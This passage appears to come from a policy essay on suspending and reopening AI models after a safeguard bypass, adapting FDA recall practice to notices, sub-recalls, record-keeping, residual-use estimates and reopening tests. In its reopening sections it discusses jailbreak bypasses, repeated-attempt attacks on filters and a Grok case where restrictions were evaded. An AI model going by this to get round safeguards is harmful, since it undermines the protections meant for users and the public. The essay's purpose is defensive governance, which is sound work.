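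Finding no copies does not mean that there are none. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in an older manual, *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, that a firm may be unable to check a recall once the product has reached individual consumers. A developer has the same problem with every private copy of its weights, so it should report private use as unknown, not as zero.

### Tell the people who depend on the model

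Under US recall rules, reproduced in eCFR, a notice should be brief, identify the product exactly, explain the hazard, give instructions and offer an easy way to reply. All of this would help when suspending a model. The notice should list the model's aliases in full, give the time of closure and warn customers to test a replacement before relying on it. Greenberg Traurig notes that a new model may need a fresh review under a company's own policies, its promises to customers or the rules of its industry.

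The provider's direct customers then have to notify their own customers. The food-safety officials' association AFDO calls this a "sub-recall" in its *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025). The FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) describes it as essential to extending a recall through the whole distribution chain. If a software company has built the model into a product for 300 clinics, the provider may not know that the clinics exist. When this step fails, the usual sign is complaints from people who received no notice, as happened with projects that relied on the deleted WizardLM files.

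The provider should also check that customers have acted. American recall plans specify one of five levels of checking, according to FindLaw's *Recall strategy*. At the top level the firm contacts every recipient, and at lower levels it contacts 10%, 2% or none. A provider could contact every company that resells the model or builds it into a product, and a tenth of its other customers. Most small customers can't keep a closed hosted model running, so contacting all of them would take time the provider needs for the resellers.

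### Keep records

A firm must state in its status reports to the FDA how many recipients it notified, how many replied and how many did not, along with the results of its checks, according to CustomsMobile. The same information would be useful to a model provider, which could then follow up with the resellers that had not replied.

The provider should record when it decided to suspend the model, when each access route closed and when the last successful request arrived. If it records only when it publicly announced the suspension, nobody can later tell whether managers or engineers caused a delay. Customers should record when they stopped using the model and what they used instead, as Greenberg Traurig recommends.

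These records may describe a working way to bypass the model's safeguards, so only a few people should be able to read them. The provider should also save them before it deletes accounts or machines, because an investigator who finds a gap in the log cannot tell whether there was no activity or the records were lost.

### How much use remains: an example

Suppose 100,000 people use a model equally at every hour of the day. Of these, 70,000 use the direct API, which closes after 2 hours, and 20,000 use cloud platforms, which close after 24 hours. The other 10,000 run downloaded copies, which nobody can shut off. After the first day, 5% of the 90,000 people who lost access return through resellers that run their own copy. A normal week has 16.8 million user-hours (100,000 users times 168 hours).

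| Route | Calculation | User-hours in the first week | Share of remaining use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | 70,000 × 2 | 140,000 | 5% |
| Clouds | 20,000 × 24 | 480,000 | 16% |
| Resellers | 4,500 × 144 | 648,000 | 22% |
| Downloaded copies | 10,000 × 168 | 1,680,000 | 57% |
| Total | | 2,948,000 | 100% |

About 17.5% of normal use remains, and more than half of it comes from the downloaded copies. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. When the share of people with downloaded copies changes, the share using the direct API changes to match.

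| Assumption | Use remaining if it halves | Use remaining if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| API closes after 2 hours | 17.1% | 18.4% |
| Clouds close after 24 hours | 16.1% | 20.3% |
| 5% return through resellers | 15.6% | 21.4% |
| 10% have downloaded copies | 12.8% | 27.0% |

The number of people who already have copies matters most, and the provider cannot change it on the day of the suspension. If the model had never been downloadable, the resellers would have had no copies to run either, and only 3.8% of normal use would have remained.

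The order of priority changes if the danger is short-lived. On the first day, 36% of normal use continues, and more than half of that comes through the clouds. A provider trying to quickly stop attacks that use a newly published bypass should therefore focus on closing access through the clouds. From the second day on, use stays at 14.5% of normal, no matter how quickly the API and the clouds closed.

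The example also assumes that all users are equally dangerous, which is unlikely. If 100 of the 100,000 users want to do harm and 60 of them already have copies, at least 60% of the harmful use continues, even though total use has fallen by more than four-fifths. A provider should estimate total use and harmful use separately, even if it can only give a wide range for harmful use.

### Rehearse before an emergency

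The FDA suggests that firms expecting complicated recalls hold mock recalls and measure the results. It also recommends naming staff with the authority to act, considering alternates, and drafting notices in advance. Nelson and colleagues add that critical suppliers can take part in exercises. For a model provider, those suppliers would be the cloud companies.

The last day of a scheduled retirement would be a good time to rehearse an emergency suspension, because customers have already had months to leave and few would be hurt. The provider could give the order at an hour the team doesn't expect, with the usual decision-maker unavailable, and time how long each access route takes to close. After the team says it has finished, the provider could ask outsiders to look for routes that are still open. The number they find is probably the most useful result, because it shows how far the provider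 can trust its own list of routes.

Safety frameworks are a weak guide here. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, a few weeks after the Fable shutdown, and none of its eight governance commitments concerns preparing for or rehearsing a withdrawal. The policy is not meant to be comprehensive, so the company may have such procedures elsewhere, and it did close both models in one evening. But customers and regulators can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic rehearses withdrawals.

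### Three ways to reopen

A provider can reopen to everyone at once, to approved users first, or with a changed safeguard. It can also combine these options, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Each option suits a different cause of suspension and needs different evidence.

| Way to reopen | When it suits | Evidence to require first | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The cause has gone completely | The fault no longer appears on any route | The same fault returns for everyone |
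| Approved users first | The danger depends on who uses the model | Users control their accounts and cannot pass access on | Requests arrive from unexpected places |
| With a changed safeguard | People got round the old one | Outsiders fail to get past it, and it blocks few harmless requests | Variants of the old technique work |

Reopening all at once makes sense when the provider has replaced a faulty version with a sound one, or when a court has cancelled the order that closed the model. The provider needs to understand the cause of a fault first, because if the fault has merely stopped appearing, nobody knows what would bring it back. Nelson and colleagues advise fixing the root causes of an incident before putting a restored system back into use, then monitoring it. Even a confident provider could first open the model to a random 1% of customers for a few hours, to limit the damage if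 it is wrong.

Reopening to approved users first quickly returns the model to people such as hospital security teams. A month without incidents among a few hundred careful organisations is good evidence for keeping their access, but very little evidence for opening the model to the public, because those organisations are unlikely to try what a criminal would try.

A changed safeguard needs the most testing. Even if a filter blocks 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The provider therefore has to show what an attacker gets from successful attempts, as Anthropic tried to do for Fable 5.

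Testers should also try variations on the technique that got past the old safeguard. Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of behaviours. A filter trained on one reported narrow bypass may stop it without stopping a universal one. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 when the model returned. Anthropic opened a programme to collect new bypasses on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws.

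The provider should also test the filter on ordinary work, because a filter that refuses everything would pass any security test. It should decide beforehand how many harmless requests the filter may block. Before reopening each route on its list, the provider should check that the new filter runs there. A cloud platform that restored the model with the old filter would undo the repair for its own customers and for anyone who moved there.

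### Suspensions without an end condition

If nobody has said what would end a suspension, the provider doesn't know what to fix, and customers don't know whether to wait or rebuild their products around another model. Officials also have little reason to reopen, because people will blame them for an attack after reopening but rarely for the work customers couldn't do during the suspension. Each time the provider answers an objection, officials can raise a new one.

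When Fable 5 returned, Constellation Research concluded that the US had no set process for approving advanced models. Anthropic noted that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. Without one, it is also hard to agree when a bypass is fixed.

A vague condition can also end a restriction too early. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced new restrictions, but Reuters journalists still got sexualised images from Grok, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. An announcement shows only what a company intends, so a regulator should ask for test results, preferably from people the company did not choose.

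Product recalls have clearer rules. Under the US rules reproduced by FindLaw, a recall ends when the firm has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected. For infant formula, the rules, also reproduced by FindLaw, require the firm to submit evidence that its recall worked and the FDA to respond within 15 days. The recall continues until the firm receives final written notice, so a late reply from the FDA does not put a dangerous product back on sale.

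A suspension order for a model could copy this by keeping the model closed until two outside teams have each tried for a week and failed to reproduce the bypass or a close variant, and the new filter blocks fewer than one in 200 ordinary programming requests. A named official would then have 15 days to approve the reopening or explain in writing which test the model had failed. If the official did neither, the model would stay closed and the case would go to someone more senior. The numbers would vary by case, but the order should set them from the first day, before either side knows which numbers would suit it.
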